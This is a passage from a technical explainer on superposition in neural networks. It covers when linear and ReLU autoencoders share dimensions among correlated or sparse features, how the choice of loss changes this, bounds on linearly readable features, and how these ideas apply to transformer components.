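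Under Prieto and colleagues' definition, all three features are in linear superposition, with a packing degree of 1.5. Their R² values add up to 3, whereas the sum for uncorrelated features could not exceed 2, the number of dimensions. The diagonal entries of P still add up to 2, so at least one is below 1. As Borobia and colleagues note, the squares in each row of a projection add up to that row's diagonal entry, so the row with the smaller diagonal entry must also contain nonzero entries off the diagonal. A tied linear network therefore cannot recover three features from two dimensions without interference.

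The cancellation works only if x_3 keeps its relation to the other two. If the network receives the input (1, 0, 0), which never occurs in these data, the output is (0.75, −0.25, 0.35). Prieto and colleagues warn of the same problem when the correlations in the test data differ from those in the training data.

### Twelve features in a ring

Prieto and colleagues generated synthetic data with twelve on-off features arranged in a ring, like the months of the year. For each sample, they chose a month, added a little noise to its position on the ring, and switched features on at random, with higher probability for those closer to that position. Neighbouring features are therefore often on together. Because each feature also has its own random draw, the covariance matrix has full rank, and a linear bottleneck with fewer than twelve dimensions cannot recover all the features exactly.

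The linear autoencoder projected the features onto the top principal components, which arranged them in a circle. The ReLU output model kept this circle only in narrow bottlenecks and arranged the features in opposite pairs in wider ones. With twelve dimensions, it gave each feature its own direction. Data with correlations shaped like a figure of eight or a sphere gave a similar result. The two models' weights were similar with two or three bottleneck dimensions but differed with more.

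### Words in Wikipedia articles

Prieto and colleagues' main experiments use text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Its value is 1 if the word appears in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and 0 otherwise. They trained ReLU output models on about 1.6 million of these blocks and tested them on another 180,000.

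January appears with February and December more often than with August. PCA arranges the features for the twelve months in a circle, and it does the same with the months' vectors from a ReLU model with 1,000 dimensions. The vectors for seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months they appear with. No two month vectors were perpendicular, and a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition.

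This is weaker evidence than the three-feature example. A model with 1,000 dimensions could give each month its own dimension, and any nonzero dot product, however small, meets the first condition. As Prieto and colleagues widened the bottleneck, the month arrows became closer to perpendicular. The arrows for Roman numerals, which are rarer words, kept their ordered arrangement at greater widths.

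In a model with 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition, which were the most frequent words, and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition. Together the two groups come to 5.7 words per dimension, but the linear group alone has fewer words than the model has dimensions. Even if words were uncorrelated, a linear decoder could reach an R² of 0.5 on as many as 1,600 of them. These counts are good evidence that the ReLU lets the model store more words than it has dimensions, but not that correlations let a linear decoder do so.

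The word "Beatles" is a clearer case of constructive interference. The model hardly reconstructs it when it is the only word in the input. On real text, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members all have an R² above 0.5. In 81% of the test blocks that contain "Beatles", the other words improve its reconstruction. If those words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false reading of "Beatles", so the model uses both correlation and filtering for the same word.

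Similarly, the readout for "Christmas" is about 0.2 when the word appears alone and higher when "December" appears with it. When all twelve months appear together, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel because their directions are spread around the circle.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circle from a symmetry in text, which is that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. But correlations between the months themselves may not be needed, because the circle remained in embeddings of moderate dimension after they removed every sentence that mentions two months. They explain this by a hidden variable that influences many words at once, which for months is presumably the time of year.

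Circles can also arise without correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, using each pair only once so that no numbers were correlated. The network still arranged the numbers in a circle, because it computes with their sines and cosines. A circle of arrows is therefore not enough to identify linear superposition without also checking which features occur together.

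### Why weight decay favours sharing

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, which has much the same effect as a penalty on their squares. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay pushes even ReLU networks towards constructive interference. To recover features separately and filter out the interference, a network needs an arrow of length about 1 for each feature it represents, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of those features. The squared weights of a projection onto m dimensions add up to only m. For 4,000 features in 800 dimensions, the total is about 4,000 for separate recovery and 800 for the projection.

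The smaller total is useful only if 800 principal components capture most of the variation in the data. Otherwise the network uses fewer weights but reconstructs the features badly. Prieto and colleagues say they lack a full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

Their experiments agree with the argument. In a model with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings, such as verbs, proper names and sports, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. Larger blocks of text, which have stronger shared structure, also let a linear decoder recover more of the ReLU model's output.

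Clusters of arrows do not show that a model has stored the words accurately, because words with an R² below 0.3 formed clusters too. The model can place a rare medical term near other medical terms even when its output cannot be used to determine whether that particular term is in the text. Such a word fails the recovery condition for superposition.

### Correlated pairs that merge

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that if two features a and b are correlated and the model has room for only one, it stores their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and drops the difference, (a − b)/√2.

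The experiment used six features in three pairs and a two-dimensional bottleneck with a ReLU output. The two features in a pair were always active together, but their values were independent. When the features were very sparse, the model arranged all six in a hexagon, with the two members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, each pair gradually merged, and when they were very dense, the solution matched PCA.

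A single pair in one dimension shows why merging helps. If the pair is active on 10% of inputs, each feature has variance 0.031 and their correlation is 0.73.

| What a linear network does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Keeps a and replaces b with its mean | 0.031 |
| Keeps a and estimates b from it | 0.014 |
| Merges a and b | 0.008 |

The merged network replaces both values with their average, so (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) both become (0.6, 0.6), and no decoder can separate the two inputs. Each feature has an R² of 0.86. By the definition of Prieto and colleagues, the pair is in linear superposition with a tolerance of 15% but not in superposition at all with one of 10%.

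Prieto and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to differences in the data. In the experiment with pairs, every principal component carries a substantial part of the variance, even those that encode differences within pairs, so a narrow bottleneck has to discard something important. In text, many words carry overlapping information about the topic, and fewer components capture much of the variation.

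The two groups agree more than their terms suggest. Elhage and colleagues found that their models tended to keep correlated features perpendicular, as happened with the months in wide bottlenecks. When there were too few dimensions for this, the models placed correlated features close together, so that interference between them was positive, and merged them only when neither arrangement was possible. In one run with six features in three dimensions, the model first learned the PCA solution and later moved to a better nonlinear one. The groups still differ over whether to call PCA superposition, since Elhage and colleagues describe the two as complementary strategies that trade off against each other.

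### What counts as a separate feature

A defender of the original claim can reply that the three-feature example contains only two separate quantities. Every linear readout is a weighted sum of the same m bottleneck coordinates plus a constant, so any m + 1 readouts satisfy a fixed linear relation on every input. If a network recovers m + 1 features exactly, the features must satisfy that relation too. In the example, the relation is x_1 + x_2 = √2 x_3. A linear network could recover a thousand features exactly from two dimensions only if two of those features determined the other 998.

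A similar limit applies to approximate recovery. If n features are rescaled to have variance 1 and a linear decoder recovers each with an R² of at least 1 − ε, the total error is at most nε. By the general theorem, the error is also at least the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, so the top m principal components of the rescaled features must explain at least a fraction 1 − ε of their total variance. When ε is small, linear superposition of many features is therefore possible only if the data are already close to m-dimensional.

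*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) makes a related distinction for neurons that are either on or off. With m neurons, a network can store only m features if they can occur in every combination, but exponentially many if they never occur together, although retrieving them then takes a nonlinearity. The third feature in the example fits neither case because the other two determine its value.

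When the covariance has rank at most m, sharing directions is also no more accurate than using dedicated ones. A network with a separate decoder can store x_1 and x_2 along perpendicular arrows, give x_3 an arrow of length zero, and estimate x_3 from the other two. This network recovers the same three features without overlapping arrows, so it does not meet the first condition for superposition. Shi and colleagues define the superposition benefit of an encoder as how much lower its loss is than that of the best encoder whose nonzero arrows are all perpendicular, when each encoder is paired with its best decoder of a given type. With linear decoders, the benefit in this example is zero.

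The reply is less convincing when the rank is higher than m. If two features each have variance 2, their covariance is 1, and the network has one dimension, the best network with perpendicular arrows stores feature 1 and estimates feature 2 from it, for a loss of 1.5. Letting both features share the dimension lowers the loss to 1, a benefit of 0.5 with a linear decoder. The dimension then holds only the sum of the two features, but the loss still counts the errors on features 1 and 2 separately. A linear decoder gets no such benefit when the features are uncorrelated.

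Counting independent quantities can also conflict with the ordinary idea of a feature. Most people would call the red, amber and green of a simple traffic light three features. Exactly one is on at a time, so each is always 1 minus the sum of the other two, and two dimensions are enough to store all three. The best tied linear network represents them as three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, and recovers them exactly. If the colours could come on independently, no linear decoder could recover all three from two dimensions.

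Linear autoencoders never superpose features, whatever the data, if we treat the principal components as the features. Principal components are always uncorrelated, so a linear network keeps m of them and drops the rest. But the claim is then true because of how we chose the features, and we no longer learn much from it about features that people can name, such as individual words.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a criterion that does not rely on PCA. It compares sets of feature directions by how many directions they contain and how many they need to describe each input. If the original features occur in every combination, any other set that is efficient by both measures needs at least twice as many features as the original set for some inputs. The features in the three-feature example do not occur in every combination, and a shorter description exists. Adding 0.71 times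 the arrow of feature 3 to each of the other two arrows gives two new arrows that describe every bottleneck vector using only x_1 and x_2, so x_3 is not a separate feature by this criterion.

The words "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, but neither is redundant, because either can appear without the other. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because the data make this natural. It argues that treating features as independent directions loses this distinction.

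### Which statements survive

The table applies three definitions to examples from this and earlier sections. The second definition uses a tolerance of 10%, and the third also requires the features to be uncorrelated.

| Example | More nonzero arrows than dimensions | Prieto and colleagues' definition | Same, uncorrelated features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken pentagon, linear readout | Yes | No | No |
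| Three features with x_3 = (x_1 + x_2)/√2, linear readout | Yes | Yes, linear | No |
| Merged pair, active on 10% of inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Two very sparse features as +1 and −1, ReLU readout | Yes | Yes, nonlinear | Yes |

The theorem that the best linear network projects onto the principal subspace does not depend on these definitions. The claim that linear networks never superpose features holds only under the third definition, with exceptions for tied variances and for the slight excess over m that a loose tolerance allows. Correlated features are counterexamples under the other two.

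Elhage and colleagues define superposition as having "more features than dimensions", and elsewhere say that it occurs when features have fractional dimensionality. PCA meets both definitions in the three-feature example, where the dimensionalities are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, even though they present PCA as the alternative to superposition. Their claim that sharing dimensions is never worthwhile in a linear model holds for the independent features in their basic experiments, but not for correlated features in general.

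The limit of m linearly independent features holds under every definition if recovery is exact. However, linear independence is a fragile test, because adding a little noise to x_3 makes all three features linearly independent while leaving each R² close to 1. For real data, the version of the limit with a tolerance is more useful, but it depends on measuring recovery by R². Garg and colleagues instead require a small error on every sparse input, and show that a linear decoder can then read exponentially many features.

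## Other measures of error allow linear superposition

The theorem about linear networks applies to squared error summed over all the features. With squared error, the best reconstruction is the nearest point on a plane, and the error depends on the data only through its variances and covariances. Most other measures of error have neither property. Under some of them, a linear network does better by letting uncorrelated features share a dimension than by dropping a feature.

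### Raising the errors to the fourth power

Suppose a network has two features and one dimension. Exactly one feature is active on each input, each feature is active half the time, and the active value is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both features then have mean 0 and variance 1/2, and they are uncorrelated.

A network that keeps feature 1 and drops feature 2 makes no error when feature 1 is active and an error of 1 when feature 2 is active. Its average squared error is 1/2. A network that superposes the features can store both along the same direction and read each at half strength, so that all four entries of P are 1/2. The input (1, 0) comes out as (1/2, 1/2), and both readouts are wrong by 1/2. The squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 on every input, so the two networks have the same average squared error, as they must when the variances are equal.

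If the loss is instead the sum of the fourth powers of the errors, dropping a feature still gives a loss of 1/2, because 1 to any power is 1. Superposition gives a loss of only 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, because the fourth power penalises one error of 1 much more heavily than two errors of 1/2.

No linear network can have an average fourth-power error below 1/8 here. By symmetry, the best constant is zero, so the errors on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the four entries of I − P. By the squared-error theorem, the squares of these entries sum to at least 1. Four numbers that sum to at least 1 have squares that sum to at least 1/4, so the fourth powers of the entries sum to at least 1/4, and averaging over the two kinds of input gives at least 1/8. A network reaches this minimum only if all four errors have size 1/2, so it must superpose the features.

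Other exponents show where the preference changes:

| Exponent | One feature dropped | Both features at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (absolute error) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 (squared error) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Unlike squared error, fourth-power error depends on how often the features take extreme values, so two data sets with the same covariance matrix can have different losses. In every row of the next table, the two features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/2, and the average squared error is 0.5 with or without superposition.

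| Data | Fourth power, one feature dropped | Fourth power, superposition |
|---|---|---|
| One feature active at a time, ±1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Two independent normal features | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Two independent features, always ±0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the superposed features agree on half the inputs, and the network reproduces both exactly. On the other half they cancel, and both readouts are wrong by 0.71. Superposition has no advantage in this case because it doesn't spread the error into smaller pieces. When features are sparse, it does spread the error this way, which gives it an advantage even though the network is linear.

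### The exponent also matters in a ReLU network

Experiments on a different kind of network provide some evidence that the choice of loss matters. In *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks with 50 hidden ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 features. Each feature was nonzero on 2% of inputs, with a value between −1 and 1. The encoder and decoder were separate matrices, with no nonlinearity after the decoder.

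With squared error, the network computed half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With fourth-power error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. The researchers had expected this because the fourth power penalises unusually large errors more.

The standard deviation of the features' squared errors, divided by their mean, measures how evenly a network spreads its error. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 for the network trained with squared error, and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the networks trained with error exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

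The bound for linear decoders explains the squared-error result. The decoder has to produce 100 uncorrelated targets of equal variance from 50 hidden values, so its squared error is at least the combined variance of 50 targets, whatever the hidden neurons compute. Computing 50 features and outputting zero for the others comes within 1% of that bound. The bound doesn't apply to other exponents, so training with them can find a solution in which features share neurons.

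The network trained with fourth-power error also made its active outputs too small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to interference, since shrinking the outputs also reduces leakage into inactive features. The half-strength readouts in the two-feature example reflect the same tradeoff. But this network has hidden ReLUs, so we can't infer from it what a trained linear autoencoder would do.

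### Counting the error on one feature only

The loss can also leave out most features. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Roe and Goldstein trained a tied linear autoencoder with 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no ReLU. Each training example had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1. Every other feature was present with probability 0.95, but with a value of at most 0.1. The loss was the squared error on the target alone.

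The trained network gave all 100 features nonzero arrows. When Roe and Goldstein activated each feature on its own, that feature had the largest output in 31 of the 100 cases. When they trained a network without any non-target features, they could fairly easily get more than 50 right. They spent about 30 hours on the project and describe their findings as interesting but uncertain.

Sharing directions does lower this loss. If the 100 arrows are evenly spaced around a circle and have the best length, the average loss is about 0.029. If two features instead get a dimension each and the autoencoder outputs the mean for the other 98, the loss is about 0.082. The small values of the other features interfere somewhat with the target's readout, but dropping a feature causes a large error whenever that feature is the target.

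The target-only loss does not include the target's effect on the other 99 readouts. Suppose the arrows have length one and only the target feature is active, with a value of 1. The target-only loss is then zero. But the next arrow around the circle is 3.6 degrees away, so its readout is 0.998 when it should be 0. The squared error over all 100 outputs is 49, whereas outputting zero for every feature would give 1.

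The correct output is also only slightly larger than its neighbours, so a neighbouring arrow that is 0.3% longer is enough to give the wrong answer. Roe and Goldstein found mistakes of this kind. If the loss leaves out non-target features, it depends only on the diagonal entries of P, so it would be zero even if all 100 arrows were identical and no decoder could tell the features apart.

Commenters on the post objected to the loss for this reason. One said that restricting it to the target felt like cheating, because the original claim about linear models was about reconstruction, which would be poor here. Another wrote that researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried similar losses and always found that ignoring inactive features made the task unrealistically easy. A network has to store features and also read them with little interference.

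Roe and Goldstein agreed that their setting was entirely different from the original linear model and that selecting the target made the experiment work. They didn't consider this cheating, because real models might have an effective way of handling a lot of interference. In the post, they also acknowledge that the loss may contain a hidden nonlinearity, since it picks out the right output as though a maximum had already removed the others. They chose this loss partly because cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, uses only the probability of the correct answer, although the softmax that produces this probability depends on every output.

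The experiment therefore shows that a linear network can benefit from superposition when the loss ignores inactive features. Computing this loss requires already knowing which features are active, so the experiment does not show that a linear readout can identify them.

### Reading every feature within a tolerance

A stricter alternative checks every readout, whether or not its feature is active, but allows each a small error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggested that the definition of a linear representation might require features to be "almost linearly readable", meaning that a linear function can recover a feature's strength up to some noise. Its author, Chris Olah, was not confident about how to formalise this.

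Garg and colleagues define one precise version, called linear accessibility. Suppose at most k features are active on any input, with values between −1 and 1. An encoder and a linear decoder meet the requirement if every readout is within ε of its feature's value on every such input. The decoder can be separate from the encoder.

This measure depends only on the largest error. Summing the errors after raising them to higher and higher powers approaches it in the limit, because the largest error eventually dominates the sum. With a tolerance of 0.1, ten thousand readouts can each be wrong by 0.07, but dropping a single feature exceeds the tolerance whenever that feature has a value of 1.

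### Why about k² log n dimensions are enough

The proof that this many dimensions suffice uses random arrows. Garg and colleagues set each coordinate of each arrow to +1/√m or −1/√m by a coin toss, so every arrow has length one. The dot product of two different arrows is then an average of m random signs, which is usually close to zero if m is large. The probability that it exceeds μ in absolute value is at most

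2 exp(−mμ²/2).

There are fewer than n²/2 pairs of arrows, so the probability that any pair's dot product exceeds μ in magnitude is less than n² exp(−mμ²/2). When m is at least 4 ln(n)/μ², this bound is at most 1. The probability is therefore less than 1, so at least one set of coin tosses gives arrows whose dot products are all within μ of zero.

With tied weights and at most k active features, the interference in any readout is then at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps it within the tolerance and gives

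m = 4k² ln(n)/ε².

For five active features and a tolerance of 0.5, this formula gives 3,684 dimensions for 10,000 features and 5,526 for a million. Squaring the number of features only doubles the number of dimensions, so a linear decoder can read exponentially many features under this measure. If the features are uncorrelated, the sum of their R² values still cannot exceed m.

### Why nearly that many are necessary

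The factor of k² comes from requiring every dot product to be below ε/k. Shi and colleagues point out that no choice of arrows avoids this factor. When there are at least twice as many features as dimensions, the earlier limit on interference implies that the largest absolute dot product, μ, is at least 1/√(2m), so keeping kμ below ε takes at least k²/(2ε²) dimensions. But this limit applies only to proofs that rely on small dot products between arrows. A separate decoder might work even when the arrows overlap heavily.

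Garg and colleagues show how much feature directions can overlap. They start with nearly perpendicular feature vectors, add one fixed vector to all of them, and add a different fixed vector to all the readout directions. The two added vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the original feature vectors, so they hardly affect the readouts. If the added vectors are three times as long as the original ones, every pair of feature directions is only about 26 degrees apart, and each feature's readout direction is about 84 degrees from the feature's own direction. The readouts still stay within the tolerance, but guaranteeing this requires many more dimensions.

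A lower bound for all linear decoders must therefore use the entries of P, not the angles between arrows. Garg and colleagues assume m is too small and construct an input on which a readout fails.

When only feature i is active, with value 1, its readout has to be within ε of 1, so every diagonal entry of P is larger than 1 − ε. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with large diagonal entries and small entries everywhere else must have high rank. The rank of P is at most m, so if m is too small, P has a large off-diagonal entry. The same reasoning applies to any group of n/(4k + 1) features, so at least one pair in each such group has an interference coefficient larger than ε/k.

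We can represent each feature as a point and connect every pair that interferes this strongly. Every group of n/(4k + 1) points contains a connected pair, so by Turán's theorem, which gives the minimum number of connections in such a graph, there are at least 2kn connections. Each connection corresponds to at least one large off-diagonal entry of P. Since P has n rows, at least one row has 2k or more of these entries.

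That row is the readout of some feature, and at least k of the large entries have the same sign. If the corresponding k features are active together with value 1, their contributions add up to more than ε, although the feature being read is absent. The readout fails, so m cannot be that small. Up to a constant that depends on ε, the number of dimensions must be at least

(k²/log k) log(n/k).

This holds when n is large enough compared with k. It differs from the upper bound mainly by the factor log k.

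The same lower bound applies if features are binary and the decoder only has to tell whether each one is present by comparing its readout with a threshold. A bias and a ReLU therefore do not help under this measure, because an increasing function cannot reverse the order of two readouts. A ReLU helps greatly under squared error because it removes small errors, but here those errors already fall within the tolerance and do not count. The errors that remain are those in which an absent feature has a readout as high as that of a present one.

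More complex nonlinear decoders can do better. In compressed sensing, a method for recovering sparse signals from few measurements, the decoder returns the input with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that could have produced the bottleneck vector. With suitable feature directions, it exactly recovers every input with at most k active features out of n, using a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k).

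### Typical inputs need fewer dimensions

The lower bound relies on an input whose interference terms all have the same sign. On most inputs, the signs vary and the terms partly cancel. With random arrows in m dimensions, each active feature contributes about 1/√m to a readout. k contributions of the same sign add up to about k/√m, but with random signs their sum is typically about √(k/m). To keep this smaller sum below a fixed tolerance, m must grow in proportion to k instead of k².

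Vompa turns this into a guarantee for tied linear readouts. The proof fixes which features are active and then draws the arrows at random, with every direction equally likely. The probability that any of the n readouts is wrong by ε or more is at most

2n exp(−mε²/(2k)).

The active values can follow any distribution between −1 and 1, as long as it does not depend on the arrows. To keep the probability of failure below δ, it is enough to have

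m = (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

For 10,000 features with five active at a time, a tolerance of 0.5, and a failure probability of one in a thousand, this gives about 670 dimensions, compared with 3,684 for the guarantee that covers every input.

Vompa checked the theory in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 24 active at once, with 40,000 trials per setting. A normal approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. But the feature directions in a trained network need not be random, and Vompa says it is unknown how much language models rely on linear access.

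| Requirement | Decoder | Dimensions, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Within ε on every input with k active features | Linear | k² log n suffices, (k²/log k) log(n/k) necessary |
| Within ε with high probability, random arrows | Linear | k log n suffices |
| Exact on every input with k active features | Compressed sensing | k log(n/k) suffices |

### Ten thousand features in 1,000 dimensions

A numerical example shows that these results are consistent with PCA, which keeps only 1,000 uncorrelated features in 1,000 dimensions. Suppose there are 10,000 features, and five of them, chosen at random, are active on each input, each with a random value of +1 or −1. The encoder gives each feature a random unit vector in 1,000 dimensions, and the decoder uses tied weights.

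The dot product of two random arrows is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03. An inactive feature receives interference from all five active features, so its readout is typically wrong by √(5/1000), or about 0.07. An active feature receives interference from only the other four, so its readout typically differs from the correct value of +1 or −1 by about 0.06. On a typical input, the worst of the 10,000 readouts is wrong by only about 0.28.

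We can therefore tell from each readout alone whether its feature is active. But the 9,995 inactive features each have an average squared error of 0.005, which adds up to about 50. The five active features have a total squared value of only 5, so a network that always output zero would have a tenth of the loss.

The next table compares several ways of producing the output. The values are averages over random inputs, and the last column shows a typical value.

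| Method | Squared error | Fourth-power error | Largest error on any feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 features kept, 9,000 dropped | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Superposition, linear readout | 50 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Superposition, linear readout divided by 11 | 4.55 | 3.4 | 0.92 |
| Superposition, readouts below 0.5 in size set to zero | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

Keeping 1,000 features gives the lowest squared error possible for a linear network, 4.5. But it reproduces only a tenth of the active features, and has about a one in 100,000 chance of reproducing all five active features. Superposition with a linear readout has about eleven times the squared error, but it gets every feature roughly right. Its fourth-power error is a sixth of that from keeping 1,000 features.

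Dividing the superposed readouts by 11 lowers the squared error almost to that of the best linear network, but it shrinks the signal as much as the interference, so active features now read only about 0.09. The squared error is low because the division reduces the many small errors on inactive features, even though it reconstructs the active features poorly.

A nonlinear threshold removes the small errors and keeps the active features. Setting every readout between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, and leaving the others unchanged, reduces the squared error from 50 to about 0.02, all of it from slight errors on the five active features. By Vompa's bound, the probability that any of the 10,000 readouts is wrong by 0.5 or more is less than three in ten million.

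The threshold still gives wrong answers on some inputs, as the worst-case bound suggests. For a typical feature, the absolute dot products between its arrow and the five other arrows that overlap most with it add up to about 0.59. If those five features are active together with the worst combination of signs, the readout passes 0.5 and the network marks the feature as present when it is absent.

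## Where a network can and cannot use superposition

In the example with 10,000 features, the encoder and the readout are both linear, and a threshold after the readout does all the filtering. This suggests that in larger networks, a linear part can store or move superposed features if a later nonlinear step reads them, but a chain of linear maps gains nothing from superposition if its target is also a linear function of the features.

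For squared error and uncorrelated outputs, the second half of the rule follows from the theorem. A chain of linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix whose rank is at most m, the width of the narrowest layer. If the chain has to output y = Ax for some fixed matrix A, the earlier proof works with the covariance of y instead of the covariance of x. The chain does best by producing the m outputs with the largest variance and replacing the others with their means.

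Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine linear and nonlinear parts. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep one vector for each token.

| Part | What it does | What can filter interference | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | Gives each token a vector | Nothing until a later part reads it | Theory, older word vectors |
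| Residual stream | Carries each position's vector, to which every layer adds its output | Nothing until a later part reads it | Theory |
| Input side of an MLP layer | Forms one weighted sum of the residual stream per neuron | The activation function | Toy models, designed networks, indirect measurements |
| Value-output path of an attention head | Moves information between positions | Nothing, once the head has chosen the positions | Algebra, a toy task, one head in GPT-2 |
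| Unembedding | Computes a score for every token | Softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities | Measurements on four model families |

### Token embedding and residual stream

The token embedding is a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that language models must represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so the columns cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

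Overlap between token vectors need not cause confusion, because exactly one token occupies each position. Suppose 50,000 equally common tokens have different unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions. The best linear readouts explain, on average, only about 2% of the variance in whether a given token is present. But a nonlinear readout can identify the token every time by choosing the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the input. This works because a unit vector's dot product with itself is 1 and its dot product with any other unit vector is smaller.

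The residual stream then carries this vector through the network, and each layer adds more features to it. Addition is linear, so it cannot remove interference. Superposition is still possible here because it does not require neurons. Elhage and colleagues give word embeddings as an example of a space that can hold superposed features even though its axes have no special role.

Some of the evidence comes from word vectors. Shi and colleagues describe a 2018 proof by Arora and colleagues that, under a simple statistical model of text, the vector for a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of one vector per meaning, with more weight on the more frequent meanings. Arora and colleagues recovered the separate meanings with sparse coding, which looks for a small set of directions that add up to a given vector.

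### The input side of an MLP layer

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, adds a bias, applies an activation function such as a ReLU, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each neuron therefore computes a linear readout and then applies a nonlinear function, in the same order as the ReLU output model.

A neuron can use its threshold to compute a new feature while filtering out interference. Suppose features are either 0 or 1, five are active at a time, and each has a random direction in 1,000 dimensions. To detect whether features 1 and 2 are both present, a neuron can add their two readouts and check whether the sum exceeds 1.5. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so interference would have to reach about 0.5 to cause a wrong answer. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) calculates the interference for threshold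 neurons of this kind, which is typically about 0.1 in this example.

The ReLU output model has one ReLU for every feature, but a real MLP layer may have to handle more features than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network whose neurons jointly detect every pair of features that are active together. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million possible pairs.

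Each of its neurons adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so its ReLU is active only if at least two features in the subset are present. To check whether two particular features are both present, a linear readout averages the neurons connected to both. Some of those neurons also respond to other active features, but when few features are active, the average dilutes these errors. The number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, but Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features this logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion. The result shows that sharing is possible in principle, but it is little guide to networks of practical size.

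Measurements on real models are less direct. Gurnee and colleagues, cited by Hänni and colleagues, found that language models represent some two-word phrases across small groups of neurons and not in any single neuron. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They estimated an effective number of features from how evenly the total activation was spread over the autoencoder's units, then divided this by the number of neurons. The ratio peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined. In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition, but in a language model it depends on how well the autoencoder finds the features. Neither study measured how much interference the activation function removes.

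The second matrix writes the layer's results back into the residual stream, where they share directions again. A linear readout directly from the residual stream is subject to the same limit, because the bound for linear decoders holds for any encoder.

### The value-output path of an attention head

An attention head copies information from some positions in the text to others. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes its two halves. The query-key half decides which positions to read, and the value-output half decides what to move from them. The output at position t is

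o_t = Σ_s a_ts W_O W_V h_s,

where h_s is the residual stream at position s, W_V and W_O are fixed matrices, and a_ts is the attention that position t pays to position s.

The head is nonlinear because its attention values come from a softmax and depend on the text. If we hold those values fixed, the rest of the head is linear, as *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) points out. Researchers use this linearity to trace features. *Observable Propagation* (2023) follows a feature through several heads by multiplying their value-output matrices, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) also treats the attention values as fixed to follow features between layers.

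Interference passes through the same matrices as the features. An attention head can ignore a position by giving it little attention, but it multiplies every feature at that position by the same number, so it cannot keep one feature and remove another that overlaps with it.

Averaging over positions can create collisions between features that are at different positions. Take two features stored as +1 and −1 on a line, and suppose one position contains only the first feature and another contains only the second. A ReLU applied at each position could read both correctly. But a head that attends equally to the two positions outputs 0, the same as for two empty positions, and nothing downstream can recover the features from that output. Features must therefore be sparse across all the positions that a head combines, as well as at each position.

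*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tests this with a single head trained on synthetic data, with 64 dimensions and up to eight features per dimension. A linear readout had to identify which of 16 relevant features were present. The head selected positions using tags that carried no information about their content, so only the value path could remove interference from irrelevant items. An ordinary head's error grew rapidly with the number of features per dimension. Letting the head attend to nothing did not help, but adding a gate brought its performance close to that of a model trained with information about the interference. The gate lost its advantage when the head had access to the content while selecting positions.

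A head's value-output path is also a narrow bottleneck. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a head in this model that lowers the scores of tokens it attends to. The paper calculated how attending to each token in the vocabulary affects every token's score, which gives a matrix with about 50,000 rows and columns but a rank of at most 64. If the head has some effect on each token's own score, the earlier limit on interference implies that at least one unwanted effect is at least an eighth as large as the intended one.

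The head works fairly well despite this. In 78% of the cases where it paid strong attention to a token in text, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. Its scores do not need to be exact, because a softmax at the end of the network compares them.

### The unembedding and softmax

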